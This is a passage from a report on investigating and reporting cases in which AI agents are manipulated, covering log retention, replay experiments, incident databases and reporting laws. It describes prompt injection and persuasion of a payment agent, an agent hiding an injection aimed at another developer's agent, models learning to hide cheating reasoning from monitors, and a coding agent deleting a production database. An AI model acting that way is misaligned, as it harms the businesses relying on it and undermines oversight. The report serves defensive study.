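Retention periods are often too short for an investigation. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a company can extend when an event merits investigation. They also suggest longer storage where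 harm is more likely or more serious, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions.

An extension only helps if someone notices the manipulation in time. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even the six-month minimum in EU law could run out before anyone recognises an attack planted gradually. For memory, it might make more sense to start the retention period when the agent last uses a note instead of when it writes one. If the agent saved a stranger's claim in January and relied on it in September, the record of the January conversation would still exist.

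Longer storage also reduces the privacy of people who never agreed to it. A purchasing agent's logs contain emails from suppliers' employees, their phone numbers, and perhaps remarks about their health or holidays. Privacy law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and Pustozerova and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study the tradeoff between retention and privacy in depth. A deployer could keep complete logs for a short time, and after that only the tool calls, the changes to memory, the identities used, and a hash of each message. If a supplier later produces its own copy of a deleted email, the hash can confirm that the text is the same. But the hash cannot restore the text, so if no other copy survives, nobody can examine the wording of a manipulation or run the agent on it again.

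Reports create a separate risk to confidentiality. An attacker might cause an incident at a company that must report it, purely to get confidential information into the report. Pustozerova and colleagues raise this possibility without citing a case, but it is another reason to keep the evidence file separate from the report.

### Testing a cause by replay

Reading the preserved logs can only identify possible causes of the agent's compliance. If a log shows a claim of authority followed by a payment, the agent might have paid without the claim. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. It cites MAST, a list of 14 failure modes that researchers derived from 150 recorded runs. One group, verification failures, also appeared often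 in runs that succeeded.

The alternative is to run the agent again with one thing changed. An investigator would restore the purchasing agent's system prompt, memory and model version as they were before the emails arrived, and use simulated copies of the bank and the supplier database so that no money could move. The investigator would then run the agent many times on the original emails, and many times on a version without the sender's claim to hold a position at the supplier. The investigator should replace that claim with a neutral phrase of similar length, because deleting it may make the email look odd, which could also affect the agent's response.

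Suppose the agent releases the payment in 26 of 40 runs (65%) with the original emails and in 8 of 40 (20%) without the claim. In this invented example, the claim raises compliance by 45 percentage points. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well systems diagnose agent failures, similarly measures the effect of a change as the difference between two success rates.

With only 40 runs of each version, some of the difference could be luck. The usual approximation for the standard error of a difference between two proportions is

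SE = √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*]

Here *p₁* is 0.65, *p₂* is 0.20, and both *n₁* and *n₂* are 40, so the standard error is about 0.098. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 26 to 64 points. The claim almost certainly made the agent more likely to pay under these conditions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 20 runs of each version and the same percentages, the interval would be about 18 to 72 points.

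A single replay would be very weak evidence. Even if the claim had no effect and the agent complied 65% of the time with either version, one run of each would show it paying with the claim and refusing without it 0.65 × 0.35, or about 23%, of the time. Some methods are vulnerable to such chance results. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. That rule suits steps with predictable results, but an agent that refuses 35% of the time anyway has a 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, chance of refusing at least once in five unaltered runs.

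The result also doesn't prove that the original payment depended on the claim. The agent sometimes pays without it, and this might have been one of those cases. If the claim never makes the agent less willing to pay, 45 of every 65 compliant runs, or about 69%, depended on it. An accurate report would describe the claim as the probable cause.

### When two tactics work together

The sender also threatened a production stoppage, and the two tactics may have reinforced each other. An investigator can test this by running the agent with both tactics, with each alone, and with neither. The numbers below are again invented, with 40 runs for each combination.

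| | With the threat | Without the threat |
|---|---|---|
| With the authority claim | 65% | 50% |
| Without the authority claim | 20% | 15% |

The authority claim adds 45 points when the threat is present and 35 when it is absent. The threat adds 15 points with the claim and 5 without it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit between interacting steps with Shapley values, which average each element's contribution over every order in which the elements could be added. Here, the claim gets (45 + 35)/2 = 40 points and the threat gets (15 + 5)/2 = 10, which together account for the 50-point difference between the emails with both tactics and the emails with neither.

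With these sample sizes, the investigator could not tell whether the tactics reinforced each other. The claim's effect is 10 points larger when the threat is present, but the 95% interval extends about 27 points either way. The number of combinations also doubles with each added tactic, so a full test of five tactics would need 32 versions of the emails.

### Limits of replay

A replay can help explain the original event only if it uses the same agent. Developers update and retire models, and a test on a successor may show only that the successor is harder to fool. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers give investigators access to the same model version, on site if necessary. Developers would then have to preserve old versions, because a deployer using a hosted model cannot do it for them.

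The agent's surroundings may also be impossible to restore. A web page may have changed, a memory note may be gone, or another agent may have sent a message that nobody saved. *CausalFlow* reruns the later steps when software can execute them, and otherwise predicts their results. A prediction may be good enough for a simple database reply, but it is much weaker for a fraudster's behaviour. If the altered emails lead the agent to ask a question it didn't ask originally, someone has to invent the fraudster's answer.

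The unaltered replay is a basic check that the setup can reproduce the agent's behaviour. If the agent complied in reality but refuses the original emails in all 40 runs, the replay is probably missing something important, and the investigator shouldn't draw conclusions from the altered version. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* criticises existing replay methods for not including a measurement that certifies the replay itself. Even a faithful replay won't reproduce the original output word for word, because a model's answers to the same input vary. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises deployers to preserve the raw output from the event.

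Replay can also identify a change that prevents compliance but does not reveal its original cause. Adding an instruction to call the supplier before paying might reduce compliance to zero, but this would only show that the instruction is a good safeguard. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges that an effective intervention may not correspond to the earliest cause of a failure. Replay methods also have little track record in real investigations of manipulation. *Causal Agent Replay*, for example, was tested on synthetic cases for which its developer already knew the right answer.

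Reading the agent's reasoning trace is not a substitute for the experiment, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as Turpin and colleagues (2023) found in work that Ezell and colleagues cite. Training can make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat on their tasks could teach them to hide the behaviour. A trace is therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence of why the agent complied. If the purchasing agent wrote that it paid because the order number matched, an investigator could replace the number with one that doesn't exist and see whether the agent still pays.

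## What can existing collections of incidents show, and what can they not?

Replaying an event can help explain why one agent complied, but it doesn't show how often fraudsters succeed or which agents they fool most easily. Public collections of incidents, some with well over a thousand records, are good evidence that a particular failure can happen, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Cases in which someone manipulated an agent are also hard to find in them.

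### How the general databases gather cases

Anyone can send a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The editors record what the sources allege but do not investigate the allegations.

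The guide's definition of near harm excludes many near misses that matter for agents. It requires that something independent of the system prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count. The bank's hold on the €48,000 would probably qualify, because the bank is independent of the pump manufacturer. If the purchasing agent's own payment limit had blocked the transfer, the event usually wouldn't qualify. Researchers therefore can't use the database to learn how often permission limits stop a manipulated agent.

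The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a more automated process. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that involve AI. One language model discards groups that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then label each article separately, and the group gets the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to write the summary and fill in details such as the type of harm.

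The monitor's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. This works poorly for fraud, which often comes to light slowly. If the press had covered the manufacturer's near miss in March and its €20,000 loss in April, the monitor would probably list them as two unrelated events.

Entries in the monitor also differ in whether they describe an actual incident or only a warning. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) covers one event with a known victim and a 30-hour outage. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers only a security company's warning that businesses are adopting agents faster than they can govern them.

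This makes trends in the totals hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reported that AI incidents appeared to be surging, rising almost 50% between April and October in the OECD's data. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses the monitor more safely, to study how media attention shifts between topics.

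### What the databases leave out about agents

The core fields in the AI Incident Database are the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, the systems involved and a description of about 500 characters. None of them covers what a manipulator said, what the agent had permission to do, or which barrier failed. Editors often couldn't add these details because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, incident reporting relies largely on public information, which excludes evidence such as reasoning traces and browser histories.

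Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they searched the database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They found 695 failures in the interaction between people and AI systems, many involving chatbots that could only talk. The sources rarely gave consistent details about approval requirements or what the system could affect, so the team compared cases only by whether autonomy was low or high.

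Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 types, none of which is manipulation. They placed three cases of manipulated agents under three different headings:

- The shop agent that customers persuaded to give away stock is an example of "accumulated behavioral drift".
- A trading agent lost about $106,200 in cryptocurrency after an attacker reached its dashboard and entered deceptive prompts. This is an example of "limited visibility", because nobody saw the queued instructions.
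- A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased as routine administration. This is an example of "no timely intervention".

These headings suit a study of what users could see, stop or undo. But a researcher who used them to count manipulations would find none, and would have to read the cases instead.

The two collections also overlap little. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database that had "agent" in the title, and only six appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common. The same calculation here gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents. However, the method assumes that being in one collection doesn't affect an incident's chance of being in the other. Both collections depend on press coverage, so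 a well-known incident tends to appear in both and an unreported one appears in neither. The true number is therefore probably higher than 53, but the overlap can't show how much higher.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* is a collection specifically about agents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) analyse the registry's 487 records as of 5 September 2026, which cover events disclosed since 2022.

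A record needs at least one source that the curators have retrieved, with a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. This rules out, for example, deepfakes and cases where someone only tricked a chatbot into writing forbidden text. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 of them as duplicates. They set aside another 52 leads that they couldn't support with a retrievable source. The quotation confirms only that a source made a claim, so the claim itself may still be false.

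The registry's test for realised harm matches the top step of the four-step scale. For example, Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. They separately record how each event became public.

| Class | How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 (84%) |
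| Safety failure | An agent failed without an adversary triggering it | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | Someone reported a vulnerability in a product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | Researchers showed that an attack could work | 86 | 3 (3%) |

People who disclose a vulnerability before anyone exploits it rarely have harm to report. One exception is a research demonstration that ran code on the computers of 16 people who hadn't consented.

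One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second person could see the curator's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly do not report a measure of agreement such as kappa. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two coders independently labeled 139 incidents, and their kappa for the 12 failure types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. This suggests that people can label public incident reports consistently, though nobody has yet shown this for manipulation tactics.

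### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The registry also includes events in which a person acted on an AI system's output, as well as failures of machines such as self-driving vehicles. Kumar and colleagues therefore limit their main analysis to the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved harm, but the records are public disclosures, so this share doesn't measure how often agents cause harm or how often their failures do. 242 of the records are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 81 out of 436, or 19%, without any agent becoming safer.

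A few prolific publishers have a large effect on the share of records that involve harm. One security research site, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved harm. Excluding them raises the share from 24% to 31% (81 of 261). Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). The remaining records are still only what people chose to publish, so 40% is no closer to a failure rate than 24% is. Enkrypt AI warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", and NASA gives a similar warning about its voluntary aviation reports.

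The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may make agents far more dangerous, but these figures can't show it, because vulnerability reports and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy level had the same mix of classes, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. They caution that some of the groups behind this adjustment contain only one or two records.

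### Using the registry to check a test suite

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 tests that pairs 17 tools a user might rely on with 62 attacks. In every test, the attacker's instruction is in the output of a tool. The tests cover three of the registry's 12 types of system: office assistants and browser agents, with 434 tests each, and coding agents, with 186.

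Every failure in InjecAgent involves an attacker, while the registry has 92 that don't, nearly all of them harmful. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database without being attacked. The tests also don't include a fraudster who exchanges messages with the agent and changes his story when it hesitates.

This comparison does not need a failure rate, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure exists. But Kumar and colleagues warn against using the number of records to decide which tests matter most.

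### Can the registry isolate conversational manipulation?

The registry's current labels don't distinguish persuasion from other attacks. Kumar and colleagues sort triggers into eight groups: indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection, malicious components, conventional vulnerabilities, misuse, the physical environment, autonomous action without an adversary, and other. The purchasing agent's three emails could plausibly go under either type of prompt injection, or under "other", which contains 113 records.

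The registry also uses ten risk categories from OWASP, a software security organisation, but these don't separate hidden commands from false stories. "Agent Goal Hijack" includes both, because it covers any content from an attacker that redirects an agent. "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" refers to people who trust an agent too much, rather than to agents that are deceived.

If the labels are correct, social manipulation can account for at most 47 of the 81 harmful records in the main analysis, because the other 34 are safety failures, which by definition had no adversary. The real number is probably much lower, since the 47 also include attacks that didn't rely on persuading the agent.

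Since the registry keeps the original description of each trigger, someone could label the tactics from the records, but the sources would often lack the necessary details. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked. The agent's access to tools is listed as "unknown" in every record, and too few sources give financial losses for Kumar and colleagues to analyse them.

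### What companies disclose about their agents

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents on 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The ledger could include both agents that someone deceived and agents that went wrong by themselves, and IT Brew does not give separate figures for the two.

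Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full disclosure of the root cause, and 12% (about 7) with the exact model and version. Manifold also found that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the core details of the agents' setup, such as system prompts and reasoning settings. Most of these disclosures would therefore give an outsider too little information to replay the event.

The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Part of that may be time before the company noticed anything. The typical delay could also be longer, because the ledger only includes incidents that someone has disclosed. An incident from September 2026, for instance, could only have been in the ledger on 30 October if someone disclosed it in less than two months.

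A delay of 70 days matters for evidence as well as for warning others, since some logs expire sooner than that.

### Collections run by companies that sell security

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and Manifold is also a security company. Both companies therefore benefit if readers conclude that agents are dangerous. This interest could influence which cases they look for and how they classify borderline ones, though it doesn't make their records false. Kumar and colleagues reduce the risk of bias by publishing their sources, separating harm from demonstrations and warning against the most alarming readings of their data. They also planned a corrections process independent of their employer, but it wasn't yet running when they analysed the registry.

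Readers should treat other collections with similar caution. PointGuard AI (2026), another security vendor, announced a tracker with nearly 80 incidents from 2025 and 2026. The company dated more than half of them to the first 90 days of 2026, but it published the announcement on 18 February, the 49th day of the year.

A collection's total also depends on which records it admits. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, which FlashLabs released in September 2026 with 354 records. Only 127 of them involve confirmed harm, and 70 are about policy, such as actions by regulators. A headline could accurately cite 354 records or 127 cases of confirmed harm, and readers might mistake either figure for the number of attacks on agents.

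### What a rate needs

To estimate how often manipulation succeeds, a deployer needs three numbers: how many events it found, how much use its agents had, and what share of events it detects. The amount of use is called exposure. If every reported event is genuine, then

estimated rate = reported events / (exposure × share detected)

Suppose that two deployers count near misses and realised incidents caused by social manipulation.

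| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported events | 12 | 4 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported events per million conversations | 12 | 40 |
| Share of events detected | 60% | 20% |
| Estimated actual events | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated events per million conversations | 20 | 200 |

Deployer B's estimated event rate is ten times higher than Deployer A's, but A reports three times as many events. A public database that listed only the counts would make A look worse.

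These estimates are uncertain because the counts are small. Even if both detection figures are exactly right, and assuming the events are independent, the standard 95% intervals are about 10 to 35 per million for A's rate and about 55 to 510 per million for B's. B's rate is clearly higher, but the true ratio could be far from ten.

The meaning of the result also depends on how exposure is measured. B might have a higher rate per conversation because more fraudsters target it. If A faces 100 attempts per million conversations and B faces 2,000, then 20% of attempts succeed against A and only 10% against B, so B's agents are harder to fool. B's customers still face the higher risk, so both rates are worth knowing. A deployer whose agents make payments might also use the number of payments, since many conversations give a fraudster nothing to steal.

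### How to estimate detection

A deployer can't count the events it missed, but it can estimate the share it detects by planting some of its own. Suppose B's security staff send the agent 100 fake frauds without telling the people who monitor it. Any payments go to accounts that B controls. The agent resists 50 of the frauds and complies with the other 50, and the monitoring staff report 10 of those 50. The detection share is 10/50, or 20%. The calculation excludes the 50 attempts that the agent resisted because B is estimating how often it notices a successful manipulation. B must also leave the planted cases out of its count of real events.

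With only 50 successful tests, the 95% interval for the detection share runs from about 11% to 33%. B's rate could therefore be anywhere from about 120 to 360 per million, before allowing for chance in the four reported events.

Planted tests probably make detection look better than it is, because security staff tend to imitate frauds they know about, and monitoring is likely to catch those. If B detects 20% of the planted frauds but only 10% of the real ones, its true rate is 400 per million, twice the 200 estimated from the tests. Varied tests, written by people who don't know how the monitoring works, should reduce this error.

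Another method is to check a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their database search had passed over and found that 23, or 8.2%, met their criteria. This implies that the search missed roughly 230 relevant records and found about three quarters of the total. The method is less practical for rare events, because at 200 events per million conversations, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two.

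### Why more reports can mean better reporting

Suppose B improves its monitoring and detects 80% of events instead of 20%. Over the next 100,000 conversations, the actual number of events falls from 20 to 15. B now reports 12 events instead of 4. Its reports have tripled although its agents have become safer, and a regulator or customer who saw only the counts would wrongly conclude that the agents had become less safe. Managers who reward low counts would also give staff a reason to stop looking for events.

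The growth of public databases is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported over 750 incidents in the database, and Wang and colleagues found 1,505 in June 2026. AI systems may have caused more harm in those two years, but people also used them more, and journalists may have covered them more closely. Without figures for exposure and detection, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the increase. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers not to present the database's counts as comparative safety rates.

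## Which reporting rules already cover these events?

Public databases mostly contain what companies, researchers and journalists chose to disclose. Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps by requiring companies to disclose events they would rather keep quiet. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. It distinguishes this from information sharing, the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

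Most of the main reporting duties apply when a particular kind of harm occurs, whatever caused it, and none is specific to deceived agents. A company may therefore have to report a leak of customer records but not a fraud that its bank blocked, even if the same false story fooled the agent both times.

### The US agencies' voluntary practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for handling incidents that arise while organisations train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because a recent executive order directs them to, according to ExecutiveGov.

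The National Law Review sets out the two main definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, that are meant to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Read literally, this definition could include a badly configured test environment that no agent has yet exploited, which would be only a hazard under the earlier definitions.

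The agencies count an action as a control incident only if it is uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. They treat actions that result from prompt injection, or from a model that someone has deliberately backdoored, as instructed, so these are not control incidents even if they resemble the agencies' examples. Those examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised changes to physical equipment, which are similar to the purchasing agent's payment and the raised alarm limit on the pump.

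The advice on evidence is useful even to deployers whose cases fall outside the definition. The recommended practices include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct the agent's trajectory, and preserving the actions and tool calls that a control rejected. Rejected calls are particularly important for near misses, because the bank may have no record of a payment that a permission limit blocked. They also include having humans verify key facts and having models from a different family cross-check the findings. A deployer that rents access to someone else's model cannot follow the recommendation to preserve model weights.

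Three of the ten practices concern reporting. An organisation should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only used them to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. After meeting its legal duties, it should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want public disclosure, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

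The document creates no duty to do any of this, and the agencies state that it is not legal guidance. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expect its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

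### Does persuasion count as an instruction?

The agencies' treatment of prompt injection and backdoors does not directly settle cases where someone talks an agent into an action, because neither attack requires a conversation. The wording of the definition suggests that most of these cases fall outside it too. The fraudster who emailed the purchasing agent was an adversarial source, and he directed it to pay a new account. The payment was still directed even though he also gave reasons and invented a job title.

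The answer is less clear when a manipulator lies without asking for anything. Suppose the fake service engineer tells the plant's agent only that the vibration sensor reads too high, and the agent decides to raise the alarm limit. Nobody directed that change, so on a literal reading it is a control incident, even though a lie caused it.

An agent can also do more than the manipulator asked. If a fraudster requests a new account number for one supplier and the agent also changes it for three related companies, the fraudster instructed the first change but arguably not the others. Other cases may have no adversary. A customer with a genuine complaint might keep pressing an agent until it gives away far more than it should, and it is unclear whether the agencies would call that customer an adversarial source.

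When one agent manipulates another, the classification depends on whose agent is being considered. In the AISI case, an agent running on Mythos 5 hid a prompt injection intended for a developer's coding agent. If the coding agent had obeyed, the event would have been a control incident for AISI, because nobody directed its agent to attack, but not for the developer, whose agent was directed by an adversarial source. A database that combined their reports could easily count the event twice under different names.

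### Why the agencies separate the two

The agencies distinguished control incidents, in which the AI system causes the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The US government already has definitions and procedures for cybersecurity incidents.

The two also need different remedies. If an agent exceeded its task without outside direction, its developer has to find out what in the agent's training or instructions led to that, and whether similar agents do the same. The practices warn developers against retraining that would reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. If a fraudster directed the agent, the urgent tasks are to close the channel he used and warn others about the story he told.

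A persuaded agent can fit poorly into either category. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) lists prompt injection as an example of an attack on AI. Its working definition requires a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, connected systems or the information in them. The false account number in the supplier's record meets that test, because someone without authority caused the record to be wrong. The €48,000 payment is harder to classify, because the agent used a permission it had, the bank's systems worked as designed, and every log accurately shows what happened.

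The same slides list sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the person it is dealing with, as a malfunction. An agent that gives in to repeated guilt-tripping or flattery could reasonably be classified that way instead. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, is more flexible and allows AI to have different roles in different events, such as victim or deceiver. A manipulated purchasing agent would be a victim in the conversation, although it also makes the payment.

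### When nobody yet knows the cause

An organisation has to know what caused an action before it can apply the definition, and often it doesn't know. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports this criticism from an expert at BeyondTrust, an identity-security company. Investigators usually don't know the agent's intent at the time of the incident, but they do have the identity it used, its permissions and a record of its actions. In those records, a misled agent looks like any compromised service account, except that it acts faster.

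Persuasion is hard to confirm because a payment record looks the same whatever led the agent to pay. Reading the emails may show within an afternoon whether someone manipulated the agent, but tracing a lie that the agent saved in its memory months earlier could take weeks. An organisation that waited for certainty before reporting would often report too late to help anyone.

It is more practical to report the observed action first, mark the cause as unknown or suspected, and correct the classification later. The October practices allow for this because they call for voluntary reports to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them rather than system compromise alone.

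TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes the broader complaint that the practices leave out the credentials and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. The practices name four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. But the systems an agent reaches also keep logs, which are evidence the agent can't write itself. The article also points out that none of the outside organisations affected by the recent incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Both critics work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in finding these gaps, but the point about logs is sound.

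### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Providers are roughly the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name.

A serious incident is one in which an incident or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

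- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" means that a provider could not avoid the duty to report merely because a fraudster deceived the system before it caused the harm. But a near miss does not trigger Article 73, even if it almost caused a death.

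The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can file an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

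Many business agents are outside this duty because they aren't high-risk systems. The Act's list includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that pay a company's invoices. An agent that adjusts pumps could count as high-risk if it is a safety component in a town's water supply, but might not in an ordinary factory.

The duty also has little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk.

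The delay also postpones the logging requirements. Under these, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Until then, a deployer's contract or its own policy usually determines how long logs are kept.

A separate rule, Article 55, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Reports under the code should also include patterns that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A regulator could therefore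 learn of a near miss, but only as background to an event that did cause harm. Developers can also report only the events they learn of, and they may not know about a payment their model made through a customer's software.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

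The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer's loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

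Catastrophic risk means, in brief, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A €48,000 fraud is far below the damage threshold. The fourth kind of event involves deception by the model, so it doesn't cover social manipulation, in which someone deceives the model.

The closest case would be an injury at a plant after an impostor persuaded an agent to change a setting. It's debatable whether this is loss of control, because the law doesn't define the phrase and the developer of the underlying model may never have had control over the plant's agent. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, so a deployer could report one itself without relying on the developer.

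New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline. Large developers must report within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires the business that deployed the agent to report anything.

A bill before the US Senate would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

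### Cybersecurity and data-protection rules

Rules that predate AI agents cover more of these events because they depend on what happened to data or services, not on the kind of software involved.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the clearest example. It defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

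European regulators have already applied these rules to a person who was deceived much as an agent might be. In *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification*, the European Data Protection Board describes a caller who posed as a telecoms customer and asked for bills to go to a new email address. The employee followed the company's identity check, which the caller passed because he knew the customer's tax number and postal address. The board concluded that the company should notify both the authority and the customer, for reasons that would also apply if an AI agent had taken the call.

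The EU's NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in sectors that include energy, water, transport and some manufacturing. This includes makers of machinery such as pumps, generally if they have at least 50 staff. A covered organisation must send an early warning of a significant incident to its national response team or authority within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

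An incident is significant under NIS2 if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. NIS2 is broader than Article 73 because it includes incidents that are only capable of causing such harm. The change to the pump manufacturer's supplier record compromised the integrity of its data and could have led to further losses, so it might in principle qualify even though the bank stopped the payment, but the sums are probably too small. For certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, EU rules set the financial threshold at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. NIS2 also has its own definition of a near miss, and organisations may report near misses voluntarily.

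Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. An early warning is due within 24 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

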